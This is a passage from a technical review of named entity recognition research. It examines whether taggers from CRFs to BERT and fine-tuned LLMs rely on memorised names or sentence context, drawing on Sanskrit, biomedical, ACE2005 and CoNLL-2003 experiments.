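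Even without annotation mistakes, the test is one-sided because it includes only cases where the usual label is wrong. Some of these cases also lack enough context to show that the label is wrong, unlike the sentences that Ghaddar and colleagues chose.

Words that can take several entity types still cause errors in newer datasets. *Human-Annotated NER Dataset for the Kyrgyz Language* (2025) gives the example of "British", which has a different type in "a British newspaper", "a British journalist" and "British English". A BERT-based tagger with a CRF often mislabelled or missed such words.

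### Rare names in a Sanskrit epic

The Sanskrit benchmark by Sarkar and colleagues lets researchers compare the same language model before and after fine-tuning. Its verses come from the Mahābhārata, and half of the test mentions are unseen. The first two columns of figures below give recall with five broad types. The other three use 18 narrower types and cover 1,227 mentions whose correct type is not the name's most common one. For example, Aśvatthāman is the name of both a warrior and an elephant.

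| Model | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen | Less common type: right | Wrong type | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 71.9% | 8.8% | 8.3% | 25.7% | 66.0% |
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 32.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 30.4% | 17.8% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 25.1% | 31.8% | 32.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, prompted | 59.3% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 28.9% | 53.4% |
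| Gemma-4-12B, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 27.2% | 25.3% | 27.4% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 86.3% | 67.2% | 59.5% | 27.1% | 13.3% |

Fine-tuning raised Gemma's recall by 17.7 points on seen names and 0.7 points on unseen ones. Qwen's recall rose by 51.4 and 7.3 points. The same names were tested before and after, so the greater difficulty of unseen names cannot explain the whole pattern, and memorising is a good explanation. But the models learned more than a list of names. Gemma's precision rose from 48.0% to 78.7%, so it found about as many unseen names as before with far fewer false alarms. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted models worked in two steps, first finding the names and then choosing their types.

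On the 1,227 mentions with a less common type, the three fine-tuned models gave a wrong type 27% to 33% of the time. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models fall back on a name's usual type. The figures support this only weakly, because Gemini and Gemma gave a wrong type almost as often without fine-tuning. Among the mentions each model found, Gemma's share of wrong types fell from 62% to 52% with fine-tuning. Gemini's share, without fine-tuning, was 31%, and it missed far fewer mentions.

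The wrong types include every other type, not just the name's usual one, so the errors don't necessarily come from memory. Some may be defensible, since two Sanskrit scholars agreed on only 79.7% of the narrower labels.

In a further test, the researchers trained one MuRIL classifier on the names alone and another on the verses with the names hidden. They measured how much each raised the probability of the correct type above a baseline that used only the frequency of each type. With the 18 types, the context added 1.19 bits on average, while the name subtracted 0.31, so predictions from the name were worse than the baseline. However, the test verses were chosen for their rare names, so this does not mean that names are generally a poor guide.

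### New synonyms and new concepts

A new string does not always refer to something new. Someone who knows about ibuprofen but has never heard of the brand name Motrin lacks only a word. Biomedical datasets often link each mention to an identifier in a medical database, which makes it possible to separate new words from new concepts. Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, divide test mentions into three groups:

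- memorisable mentions, whose string occurs as a name in training
- synonyms, whose string is new but whose concept occurs in training
- new concepts, whose string and concept are both new.

Between 62% and 65% of the test mentions in their three datasets are memorisable. A plain list of the training names found 89% to 97% of these. The table gives recall for BERT and for BioBERT, a version of BERT with further pretraining on biomedical papers:

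| Dataset | Model | Memorisable | Synonyms | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | BERT | 95.0% | 79.0% | 70.7% |
| NCBI-Disease | BioBERT | 95.5% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| BC5CDR diseases | BERT | 91.5% | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| BC5CDR diseases | BioBERT | 93.3% | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| BC5CDR chemicals | BERT | 97.0% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| BC5CDR chemicals | BioBERT | 97.8% | 82.1% | 87.0% |

On the BC5CDR diseases, the list found 96.7% of the memorisable mentions, more than either neural model, although its precision was lower. High recall on this group therefore does not show that a model can do more than look names up.

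Biomedical pretraining helped mainly with the other two groups, though the pretraining data may have included texts about many of the "new" concepts. BioBERT was also better at finding new concepts than synonyms in two of the three datasets, so a concept's novelty does not seem to be the main difficulty.

Kim and Kang found that the form of a name was a clearer cause of missed mentions. They collected 5,000 sentences containing "COVID-19", a disease that did not exist when BioBERT was pretrained. BioBERT found 45.7% of the occurrences after fine-tuning on NCBI-Disease and 3.4% after fine-tuning on the BC5CDR diseases. The context often shows that COVID-19 is a disease, as in "treatment of COVID-19 patients with hypoxia". When the researchers shortened the name to "COVID" and changed nothing else, recall rose to 85.8% and 55.1%, respectively.

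They also changed the training names. NCBI-Disease contains one disease name with a similar form, "EA-2", and shortening it to "EA" cut recall on COVID-19 from 45.7% to 11.2%. BC5CDR has no such disease name, but it has many chemicals with names like "FLA-63", from which a model could learn that names of this form are not diseases. Replacing ten of BC5CDR's disease abbreviations with invented names such as "IST-5" raised recall from 3.4% to 27.6%. A larger dataset was not enough by itself, since BioBERT found only 12.7% of the occurrences of COVID-19 after training on MedMentions, which has several times as many disease mentions.

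These experiments show that BioBERT relied heavily on the form of names even when the context was sufficient. However, they cover only one name, which is unusual for a disease. BioBERT's sensitivity to "EA-2" also suggests that a name regularity can come from very few training examples, in which case it is hard to distinguish from a memorised name.

Models can also make errors on unseen names because they have memorised labels for single words. Kim and Kang examined 100 of BioBERT's errors on synonyms and new concepts in BC5CDR and attributed 36 to this cause. In training, "encephalopathy" was always the first word of a name, so the model left out "acute" in "acute encephalopathy". The attribution depends on the researchers' judgement, but a training method that gives less weight to these word statistics corrected the "acute encephalopathy" error.

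New concepts remain a problem. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, in which a model lists the concepts in a text without marking where they occur. They found that training labels written by a large language model helped with unseen concepts but could not fully replace human annotation.

### How much the training and test concepts overlap

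How well a test set can measure performance on new concepts depends on how many it contains. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* compares the concept identifiers in the training and test data, as well as the words and name strings. It uses Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct items found in both sets divided by the number found in either.

In CellLink, the collection of cell types, the overlap is 40.6% for concepts but only 9.1% for name strings. Researchers build new cell names from familiar parts, as in "resting CD4 memory T cells", and CellLink averages 3.74 different strings per concept. Good performance on its unseen strings shows that a model can recognise new wordings for known cell types, but is weak evidence that it would recognise a cell type absent from the training data.

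A low overlap does not prove that most test concepts are new. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* treats NCBI-Disease as a real test of new concepts because its concept overlap is only 19.6%. But Jaccard overlap is bound to be low when the training set is much larger than the test set. If 600 concepts occur in training and 200 in the test set, with 130 in both, the overlap is 130/670, or 19.4%, even though 65% of the test concepts also occur in training.

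The measure also counts each concept once, however often it occurs. Kim and Kang count mentions instead, and they find that only 81 mentions in the NCBI-Disease test set, or 10.3%, are of new concepts. A model could miss all of them and still have a recall of nearly 90%.

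## Training on data with the names or contexts scrambled

A direct way to test what a model has learned is to change the training data, retrain the model and measure what it can no longer do. A gap between its scores on seen and unseen names does not show this, because those names differ in more than whether they occurred in training. Lin and colleagues replaced names in the training data with random strings, and concluded that when names recur, a model memorises them and learns less about context.

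### Why training favours names

Consider a simple model that decides only whether a mention is a person. It has one weight for each name and one for each context phrase, adds the two that apply, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_{\text{name}}+w_{\text{context}})}}$$

Training changes each weight in small steps, in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's loss changes with that weight. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. For a mention that is a person, both weights get the same update,

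$$\Delta w_{\text{name}}=\Delta w_{\text{context}}=\eta\,(1-p)$$

where η sets the step size. As p approaches 1, both updates shrink towards zero, whichever weight made the answer right.

Suppose "Putin" occurs in four training sentences, each with a different context phrase, and all the weights start at zero. All four sentences update the name's weight, but only one updates each phrase's weight, so the name's weight grows four times as fast. When it reaches 4 and the phrase weights reach 1, the model gives "person" a probability of 0.993 in all four sentences. A new name still has a weight of zero, so with one of the same phrases the probability is 0.73.

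By then the model has almost stopped learning, because its updates are proportional to its error, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. Doubling the weights would take over 140 times as much training as it took to reach their current values. If the model had no weight for the name, the original amount of training would have raised each phrase's weight to about 3.3 and the probability for a new name to 0.97. The phrases were good cues, but the model learned less from them because the name's weight left little error to correct.

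These figures are only an illustration, because a real tagger chooses among many types and mixes the name with its context in shared layers. But researchers have found the same effect in larger models. In *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006) trained a classifier on artificial data with one strong cue and ten weak ones. When they removed the strong cue at test time, accuracy fell sharply, even though the weak cues together carried the same information.

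They also tested the idea on CoNLL-2003. They trained one CRF with features for short sequences of letters and another with lists of known names. The two combined scored 86.61, compared with 85.45 for a single CRF trained on all the features. The combined model is itself a single CRF whose weights are averages of the originals, so ordinary training could have produced the same weights but did not. Part of the gain may come from averaging, which also tends to reduce overfitting. Letter sequences and name lists are both evidence from the name itself, so the experiment does not show that learning from names keeps a model from learning from context.

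The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which shows that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In one experiment, the researchers brightened all the training photographs of dogs and darkened those of cats. The trained network then classified unaltered photographs by brightness alone.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the strength of feature i in the training data, and z<sub>j</sub>* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

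$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

Making one feature stronger makes the network respond less to the other. The researchers prove this for a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. They expect serious harm only when the difference in strength is large. They also note that starvation may help if the strong feature is still reliable in new data, because it can keep the network from fitting weaker features that would not generalise.

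Training for longer does not necessarily correct the imbalance, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They gave a linear model one cue that was always right and another that was ten times as large but right for only 90% of the training examples. The model classified every training example correctly. On test data where the larger cue was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, and it was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

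Their explanation is that this kind of training tends towards the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that classify every example by a sufficient margin. In the Putin example, a name weight of 4 and four phrase weights of 1 have squares that add up to 20. Reaching the same total score from the phrases alone would require four weights of 5, whose squares add up to 100. Longer training therefore makes all the weights larger but keeps the name's weight four times as large as each phrase's. The proof by Puli and colleagues assumes that one cue always determines the label, which is true of a constraining context but not of most sentences.

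### Replacing names with random strings

Lin and colleagues altered ACE2005 (the collection also called ACE05) in four ways:

- **Name permutation** replaces each name with a random string of words and uses the same string wherever that name occurs, in training and test data alike. The string's form gives no clue to its type, but a model can still memorise it.
- **Mention permutation** draws a new string for every single occurrence. Memorised strings are then almost useless on the test data, so the model has to rely on context.
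- **Context reduction** keeps only some of the training sentences, makes copies of them and fills the copies with names of the same type from the full training data.
- **Mention reduction** keeps all the training sentences but fills them with a small selection of the original names.

Here is how each change affects two training sentences and a test sentence, slightly shortened from their example:

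| Version | Training sentences | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | [Putin] concluded two days of talks. [Blair] spoke to [Bush] on April 5. | [Putin] will face re-election. |
| Name permutation | [the united] concluded two days of talks. [Hillsborough] spoke to [analysts] on April 5. | [the united] will face re-election. |
| Mention permutation | [the united] concluded two days of talks. [Hillsborough] spoke to [analysts] on April 5. | [which girl] will face re-election. |
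| Context reduction | Three copies of the sentence about talks, with [Putin], [Blair] and [Bush] | [Putin] will face re-election. |
| Mention reduction | [Blair] concluded two days of talks. [Blair] spoke to [Blair] on April 5. | [Putin] will face re-election. |

The experiment used BERT with a CRF on top, and ACE2005 as the dataset because its annotators marked pronouns and phrases such as "the president" as well as names. If only names were marked, a model could not distinguish a random string that stood for a name, which it should mark, from one that stood for a pronoun, which it should not. In the original data, 58.4% of the 2,314 test mentions are seen in training.

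| | Original | Name permutation | Mention permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all mentions | 81.8 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| F1, people | 86.3 | 73.4 | 61.8 |
| F1, organisations | 76.5 | 44.3 | 39.4 |
| F1, countries, cities and similar | 80.9 | 49.7 | 33.3 |
| Recall, seen strings | 89.1% | 76.3% | – |
| Recall, unseen strings | 79.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

With name permutation, the model still found 76.3% of the strings it had seen in training, and its precision on them was 82.5%, almost the same as on the original data. Random strings have no regularity to learn, and context alone gave a recall of about 50%, so much of the remaining recall probably came from memorised strings. BERT can evidently learn an arbitrary list of names from a few thousand sentences and use it accurately.

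Recall on unseen strings fell from 79.1% to 46.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model needs name regularity to recognise new names. That is probably right, but part of the drop has other causes. BERT learned in pretraining that "the united" usually comes before a word like "states" or "nations", so "the united will face re-election" is a strange sentence and also lacks a recognisable name. The vectors for the surrounding words also depend on the string, so a strange string can make the context harder to use.

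Random strings could also make some mentions easier to find. A model trained on thousands of altered sentences could learn that words that do not fit the grammar are probably a mention. This would help it mark the mention's boundaries but not choose its type. The 54.0% recall with mention permutation is therefore an uncertain measure of how much BERT can infer from ordinary context.

### Do repeated names weaken the learning of context?

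Recall on unseen strings was higher with mention permutation than with name permutation (54.0% against 46.7%), as was precision (49.4% against 38.3%). In both cases the unseen strings are random, so the model can use only the context. The training sentences are also the same apart from the strings. Lin and colleagues infer that the model trained with name permutation had memorised repeated strings instead of learning the context patterns. They conclude more generally that high mention coverage weakens a model's ability to learn from context.

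However, the two figures come from different test mentions. Name permutation preserves repetition, so its unseen group contains only the roughly 42% of mentions that were unseen in the original data. With mention permutation, almost every test mention is unseen. The published precision and recall on unseen strings confirm this, since they combine to an F1 of 51.6, the same as the score for all mentions.

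The additional mentions may be easier. They include the most repeated strings in ACE2005, many of them pronouns, and a gap before "said" or "told" is easy to identify as a person. If mention permutation did not help at all with the original unseen group, recall on that group would stay at 46.7%. Overall recall would still be 54.0% if the model found 59% of the additional mentions, and a 12-point difference between the groups is quite plausible.

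Recall within each of the four largest types was also 4 to 11 points higher with mention permutation, so a different mix of types cannot fully explain the increase. But the mix of pronouns, descriptions and names can also differ within a type. Researchers could settle the question by scoring both models on the mentions that were unseen in the original data.

The conclusion also does not distinguish coverage from repetition. Coverage depends partly on the test data, which a model does not see during training, but repetition of names within the training data could weaken its learning of context, as in the example with four sentences about Putin. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. Babl and colleagues found that scores on unseen names rose slightly as contamination increased. This is weak evidence that coverage itself does no harm, and little can be inferred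 from it about repetition.

### The same question in natural sentences

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust NER Datasets*, looked for the effect without using random strings. They compared the name and context of each mention using one BERT classifier for names alone and another for sentences with the names hidden, much the same method that Sarkar and colleagues later applied to the Sanskrit verses. In all six datasets, names were more informative than contexts on average. In CoNLL-2003, the name and the context were about equally informative for 78% of mentions, the name was more informative for 14%, and the context for 8%.

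They then trained taggers on 1,000 random examples plus 1,000 more of one of these kinds. The test sets stayed the same, and two of them were designed to be difficult, one with names absent from the training data and one with ambiguous names, such as a person called Apple. These are the F1 scores:

| Added examples | CoNLL-2003, new names | CoNLL-2003, ambiguous names | ACE2005, new names | ACE2005, ambiguous names |
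|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 40.7 | 73.9 | 39.0 |
| Name more informative | 63.8 | 40.9 | 73.6 | 40.8 |
| About equally informative | 64.1 | 41.6 | 74.5 | 42.0 |
| Context more informative | 68.0 | 44.9 | 76.6 | 42.9 |

Examples with equally informative names and contexts hardly changed the scores on new names, even though their contexts were good enough to learn from. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model learned mainly from the names in these examples. This fits the gradient argument, since a name that already predicts the label leaves little error for the context to correct. The examples with more informative contexts raised the scores on new names by 3.7 points on CoNLL-2003 and 2.7 on ACE2005. More data alone cannot explain the difference on CoNLL-2003, because all three additions raised the score on the ordinary test set by 0.4 or 0.5 points.

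Practice with unusual names could also explain the gain, because when a context is more informative than the name, the name is often rare, complicated or ambiguous. Ma and colleagues did not add equally unusual names in uninformative contexts, which would have separated the two explanations. Still, their experiment is better evidence than the comparison of permutations, because every model was scored on the same mentions in readable sentences.

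*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) found no improvement from varying organisation names in training, which should help if repeated names crowd out context. It compares two taggers trained for 16,000 updates on the same texts, but with organisation names swapped for other real ones half of the time for one tagger. The researchers kept the original names. They point out that a swapped name may not fit its sentence, so the damage to the context could have cancelled out any benefit.

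### How many contexts a model needs

Lin and colleagues used context reduction and mention reduction to study how much training data a model needs for each kind of evidence. They kept between 5% and 100% of the sentences or names, and also trained on random samples of the sentences for comparison. With context reduction, the scores for people, organisations, and countries and cities stopped improving noticeably beyond about 30% of the sentences. The score for facilities, such as buildings and airports, kept rising, perhaps because this category has far fewer examples. With mention reduction and random sampling, scores kept rising as the training data grew.

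They conclude that a pretrained model can learn enough context patterns from a moderate number of sentences, and that further data mainly teach it more about names. But the gradient argument suggests that extra sentences may have made no difference because the model was relying on the names, not because it had learned all it could about context. With context reduction, the model still had all the original names to learn from, and more than half of the test mentions had been seen in training. Repeating the experiment with each mention replaced by a new random string would show which explanation is right, since the model would then have to use the context.

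To check their conclusions on real text, they built a dataset of Wikipedia sentences that mention films, television series, songs or books. Their titles are less regular than the names of people or places, and a training set of 5,000 sentences covered only 27% of the test mentions. Recall was 86.3% on seen titles and 71.1% on unseen ones, a gap of 15 points. The gap was 10 points in the original ACE2005 data and 30 points with name permutation.

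The wider gap fits the idea that less regular names are harder to recognise when they are new. But it is only half as wide as the gap for random strings, so real titles are a much milder problem. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to capital letters and partly to Wikipedia's formal style, in which phrases like "in the film" often introduce a title. BERT's pretraining text also included Wikipedia, so it may have contained many of the "unseen" titles.

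Scores on the Wikipedia data improved little beyond about 3,000 training sentences, which Lin and colleagues take as further evidence that models need only moderate amounts of data to learn context patterns. This test avoids random strings, but each additional sentence brings new titles as well as new contexts, so it cannot separate their effects. The researchers also did not vary how often each title occurred, so the test does not show whether repeated names make models learn less from context.

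## Hiding the name or hiding the sentence around it

Replacing a name with a random string hides the name but also makes the sentence strange. Researchers can instead give one model only the words to be labelled and another only the words around them, then compare both with a model that gets the whole sentence. Ma et al. and Sarkar et al. used such pairs of classifiers to rate individual mentions. Agarwal et al. built whole taggers on the same principle and also asked people to label words they could not see.

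### Taggers with half of the input

Their simplest system is a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag from the training data. If the word is new, or two tags tie, it gets the tag O. The word-only system is a logistic regression that computes each tag's probability from the word's GloVe vector. GloVe vectors are pretrained on web text, so the regression can label a new name if its vector resembles those of names in the training data. Neither system uses the rest of the sentence.

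The context-only system is a BiLSTM-CRF with one change. Normally, the vector for word i joins the states of the two LSTMs after both have processed that word. Here it joins their states at the neighbouring words:

$$x_i^c=[\,h^{fw}_{i-1}\,;\,h^{bw}_{i+1}\,]$$

The forward state h<sup>fw</sup> summarises the sentence up to the previous word, and the backward state h<sup>bw</sup> summarises it from the end back to the next word. When the model labels "Romanov" in "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne", it uses "Nicholas" from the left and "abdicated the throne" from the right. This hides only the word being labelled, so when a name has several words, the "context" includes the other parts of the name.

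Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a word-only version of BERT on single words. To test context alone, they used the ordinary fine-tuned model and, at test time, replaced one word at a time with a placeholder that had no meaning in BERT's vocabulary, rather than training a context-only version.

The table gives word-level F1. The CoNLL-2003 and WikiGold columns are for models trained on CoNLL-2003. WikiGold is a collection of tagged Wikipedia text. The results on MUC-6 are for models trained on MUC-6.

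| Model | CoNLL-2003 | WikiGold | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Word-only regression | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| LSTM-CRF, words before only | 50.8 | 28.4 | 64.7 |
| LSTM-CRF, words after only | 56.6 | 29.6 | 59.2 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, full | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
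| BERT, full | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |

On all three test sets, even the lookup table beat the BiLSTM-CRF that had only the context. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these systems learn mostly the words themselves. But context still contributes a good deal. A CRF with fine-tuned word vectors, which can use the tags of neighbouring words but not the wider sentence, scored 79.0 on CoNLL-2003. The full BiLSTM-CRF scored 12 points more there, and 10 or 11 points more on the other two test sets.

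The context-only scores may also be too low because the models were poorly trained. A CRF with fixed GloVe vectors scored 65.6 on CoNLL-2003, while the regression scored 77.2 with the same kind of vectors. A CRF can match the regression by giving every transition between tags the same score, so this one was probably trained poorly. The researchers used the same training settings for the context-only models.

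### Finding a name and choosing its type

A tagger has to notice that a word belongs to a name and then choose the type. Agarwal and colleagues also scored the first step alone, counting a word as correct if the model marked it as part of any name. Dividing the ordinary recall by this more lenient recall gives the share of correctly noticed words that also got the right type:

| Model | CoNLL-2003: noticed | Of these, right type | WikiGold: noticed | Of these, right type |
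|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-only regression | 86.9% | 86% | 74.8% | 65% |
| BiLSTM-CRF, context only | 58.0% | 90% | 27.1% | 79% |
| BiLSTM-CRF, full | 96.8% | 94% | 79.2% | 77% |
| BERT, word only | 95.4% | 84% | 82.8% | 66% |
| BERT, context only | 74.7% | 86% | 91.5% | 83% |
| BERT, full | 98.3% | 95% | 87.9% | 85% |

Given only the context, the BiLSTM-CRF missed 42% of the name words in CoNLL-2003, but it usually assigned the right type to those it detected. The low overall scores for context therefore come mainly from the difficulty of telling that a hidden word is a name. In English, a capital letter is often enough to identify a name, and hiding the word also hides its capital.

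On WikiGold, BERT chose the right type for 83% of the name words it noticed from context alone, compared with 66% of those it noticed from the word alone. The two percentages cover different words, but context-only BERT noticed more than nine in ten name words, so its success was not limited to a few easy cases. Some of that success will have come from the visible parts of longer names. Even so, the finding that names matter more than context holds mainly for noticing names, and for test data whose names resemble those in training. In CoNLL-2003, 64.6% of the name words in the test set also occur in training, compared with 41.6% in WikiGold.

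Removing the sentence altogether shows how strongly models respond to capitals. In *Named Entity Recognition*, Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019) gave 2,000 strings of random words and letters, some with capitals and some without, to taggers trained on CoNLL-2003. The strings contained no names, but a BERT tagger marked 3,086 and Flair marked 1,404. The models had never processed such text before, so the result is weak evidence of how often they make this mistake in real sentences.

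### Hiding a word only at test time

Context-only BERT has a precision of only 43.1% on CoNLL-2003. Going by the counts that Agarwal and colleagues published, it marked about 16% of ordinary words as names when the placeholder hid them. The figure was about 20% on WikiGold but only about 3% on MUC-6.

The placeholder may be part of the reason. BERT had no chance to learn what the placeholder meant during fine-tuning, so its effect on the output depends partly on whatever weights the model already had. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes this as a general problem with explaining a model by deleting parts of its input. The altered input is unlike the training data, so the new prediction depends on more than what the model learned about the deleted word.

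Training with placeholders would avoid the problem but would produce a different model. A BiLSTM-CRF trained on context alone has nothing else to learn from, so its score indicates how much useful information the context contains. Masking a word in an already trained BERT model tests what that model can do without the word, which may be less than it could have learned to do. The two sets of context-only scores are therefore not a fair comparison of how well the architectures use context.

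### Context patterns that belong to one collection

A model that gets only the context can still memorise patterns in it. In CoNLL-2003, about a third of the organisations in the test set and 25.9% of those in the training set occur in sentences with sports scores. Neither MUC-6 nor WikiGold has any organisations in such sentences. In MUC-6, about a third of the people in the test set and 27.5% of those in the training set follow a title such as "Mr.".

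The scores of the one-sided models fit these counts. In a line such as "France 0 Italy 1", the number comes after the team, and on CoNLL-2003 the words after a name were more useful than the words before it (56.6 against 50.8). A title comes before the name, and on MUC-6 the words before were more useful (64.7 against 59.2), while adding the words after lowered the score to 61.1.

When the models trained on CoNLL-2003 were tested on WikiGold, the context-only BiLSTM-CRF's score fell by about half, from 59.8 to 30.2. The word-only regression's score fell by less than a third. The context patterns learned by the BiLSTM-CRF were therefore more specific to CoNLL-2003 than the word patterns learned by the regression. The sports scores in CoNLL-2003 are probably one reason, though Wikipedia prose differs from news in many other ways.

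BERT's context-only score was almost the same on CoNLL-2003 (51.6) and WikiGold (52.2), while its word-only score fell from 80.3 to 58.0. BERT had already learned about context from a large amount of text, including Wikipedia, so it depended less on the wording of sports reports.

### A gate for the word and a gate for the context

Separate taggers do not show how a single model weighs the two kinds of evidence when it has both. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a BiLSTM-CRF that keeps them apart until the last step. It shortens the word's GloVe vector x<sub>i</sub> to a word-only vector, computes the context-only vector as before, and derives two gates from the pair:

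$$x_i^w=W_w x_i$$

$$g_w=\sigma\!\left(W^{gw}[x_i^w;x_i^c]\right),\qquad g_c=\sigma\!\left(W^{gc}[x_i^w;x_i^c]\right)$$

$$x_i^{wc}=g_w\,x_i^w+g_c\,x_i^c$$

The matrices W are learned, and σ squeezes its input to a number between 0 and 1. A word gate near 0 would shut out the word, and a context gate near 0 would shut out the context. The CRF chooses the tags from the weighted sum. These are the average gate values on CoNLL-2003:

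| Word to be labelled | Context gate | Word gate |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a name, labelled correctly | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| Part of a name, labelled wrongly | 0.906 | 0.651 |
| Ordinary word, labelled correctly | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| Ordinary word, labelled wrongly | 0.900 | 0.613 |

For name words, the context gate's average was the same whether the model was right or wrong, while the word gate's was much lower when the model was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies too much on the word. The figures do suggest that the model did best when it could use the word. But if relying too much on words caused the errors, we would expect the word gate to be high on those errors rather than low.

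A simpler explanation is that some words are unfamiliar or ambiguous. The model may have learned to lower the word gate for these words, and it would make more mistakes on them whatever the gate's value. The gate value would then correlate with errors without causing them. Testing this would require fixing the gate at a higher or lower value and counting how many predictions changed.

A gate multiplies a vector, and a long vector with a small gate can contribute more than a short vector with a large one, so a context gate of 0.906 and a word gate of 0.831 don't show that context counts for more. BERT's attention weights, which control how much each piece of the input contributes to another, are even less informative. They are spread over many layers and word pieces, and when the researchers averaged them or took the largest, they got similar values for the word and the context in every case.

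### How much people can infer from the context

How much a better context model can help depends on how often the context determines the type. In the human study described earlier, three annotators chose one or more types for each hidden word. The researchers repeated an item in every batch of ten and dropped annotators who answered it inconsistently. The majority answer was right for only 47 (23.5%) of the 200 words that the context-only BiLSTM-CRF got wrong.

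The context-only BiLSTM-CRF missed 47.9% of the name words in CoNLL-2003. If people could identify 23.5% of those, adding their correct answers would raise recall by about 11 points, from 52% to 63%. This estimate is rough because the 200 errors also include ordinary words that the model labelled as names.

For many of the other words, the context was misleading. In one sentence, about a brawl between students and "restaurant owners in" a hidden word, all three annotators chose a place, but the word was "October". A model that relied only on this context would be wrong too. Agarwal and colleagues infer that a good tagger must also detect when the word should override the context.

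When annotators saw the same 200 words without context, they got 132 right, nearly three times as many. The researchers had picked these cases because context had failed, so the comparison is biased towards the word.

But a careful reader could probably do better than 23.5%. In "the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini", all three annotators chose "person", although the missing word is almost certainly a country. Other cases inflate the figure because part of the name was visible. In five of the seven correctly answered examples that the researchers print, the hidden word is next to other words of the same name, as in "Gulf ___ Mexico".

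Human performance is not a firm upper limit for models either. Context-only BERT was right on 65.9% of the words that people had identified and 49.3% of those they had not. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned similar contexts from the training data. If so, some of its advantage comes from memorised phrasing. Knowledge from pretraining may also help. For example, the annotators reached no majority on a sentence about a man "put to death in ___'s electric chair", but BERT correctly chose a place, possibly because it had been pretrained on text about executions in Florida.

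Stanislawek and colleagues asked what information would have corrected a model's errors. Linguists and data scientists reviewed the names of people, places and organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test set that at least one of five taggers got wrong. They judged that the sentence was enough to correct 300 of BERT's 472 errors. For 170, the reader would need the rest of the document, for instance to learn from an earlier sentence that Zywiec is a brewer. The share of solvable errors is much higher than in the study with hidden words, mainly because these annotators could see the name and use what they knew about it. The judgement was also difficult, and the annotators at first agreed only 70% of the time.

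In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) hid whole names in relation extraction, a related task in which a model decides how two marked names are connected, for example as a company and its founder. BERT had an F1 of 68.3 with both names and context visible, 57.0 with only the context and 46.6 with only the names, so context was more useful here. Replacing each name with its type gave 68.6, which suggests that the names contributed little beyond their types.

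Peng and colleagues also examined a sample of the errors that BERT made only when the names were hidden. In 42% of them the context contained a clear pattern that the model had missed, in 31% it had no usable pattern, and in 27% it was ambiguous without the names. They suspect that BERT had used the names to get the first group right when it could see them. They also give one case where a name apparently misled it. The sentence says that a woman was born in Washington state, but BERT answered that she lived there. In the training data, "Washington" had occurred only with the relation for state of residence.

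How well these results generalise depends on the model and dataset. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) repeated the comparison on several relation-extraction benchmarks, and in some cases models performed better with the names alone than with the text alone.

Agarwal (2023), in *Practical Named Entity Recognition*, a doctoral thesis, sets out what limits a tagger on new text. Agarwal argues that a model should get the type right in any constraining context. Everywhere else the model needs to know the name. A rough formula for this is

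$$\text{share right}\approx q\,a+(1-q)\,k$$

where q is the share of names in constraining contexts, a is how often the model makes correct use of such a context, and k is the share of the remaining names that it can label from training or pretraining. With q at 40%, a at 90% and k at 50%, the model gets 66% right. Perfect use of context would add only 4 points, while raising k to 80% would add 18. These numbers are invented, but they show why better use of context cannot replace knowledge of names if most contexts leave the type open. The practical advice in Agarwal's thesis is to collect representative training data for each area where a tagger will work.

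### Combining models with perfect hindsight

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much a tagger could gain by weighing its evidence better. They imagined an oracle that has the outputs of several models for each word and picks a correct one whenever there is one. These are the F1 scores:

| Models available to the oracle | CoNLL-2003 | WikiGold | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-CRFs for words before and words after | 75.3 | 49.3 | 85.3 |
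| The same two and the word-only CRF | 92.2 | 72.4 | 94.9 |
| BERT, word only and context only | 92.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| BERT, word only, context only and full | 96.5 | 90.1 | 98.5 |
| Context-only BiLSTM-CRF and context-only BERT | 83.7 | 79.0 | 84.6 |

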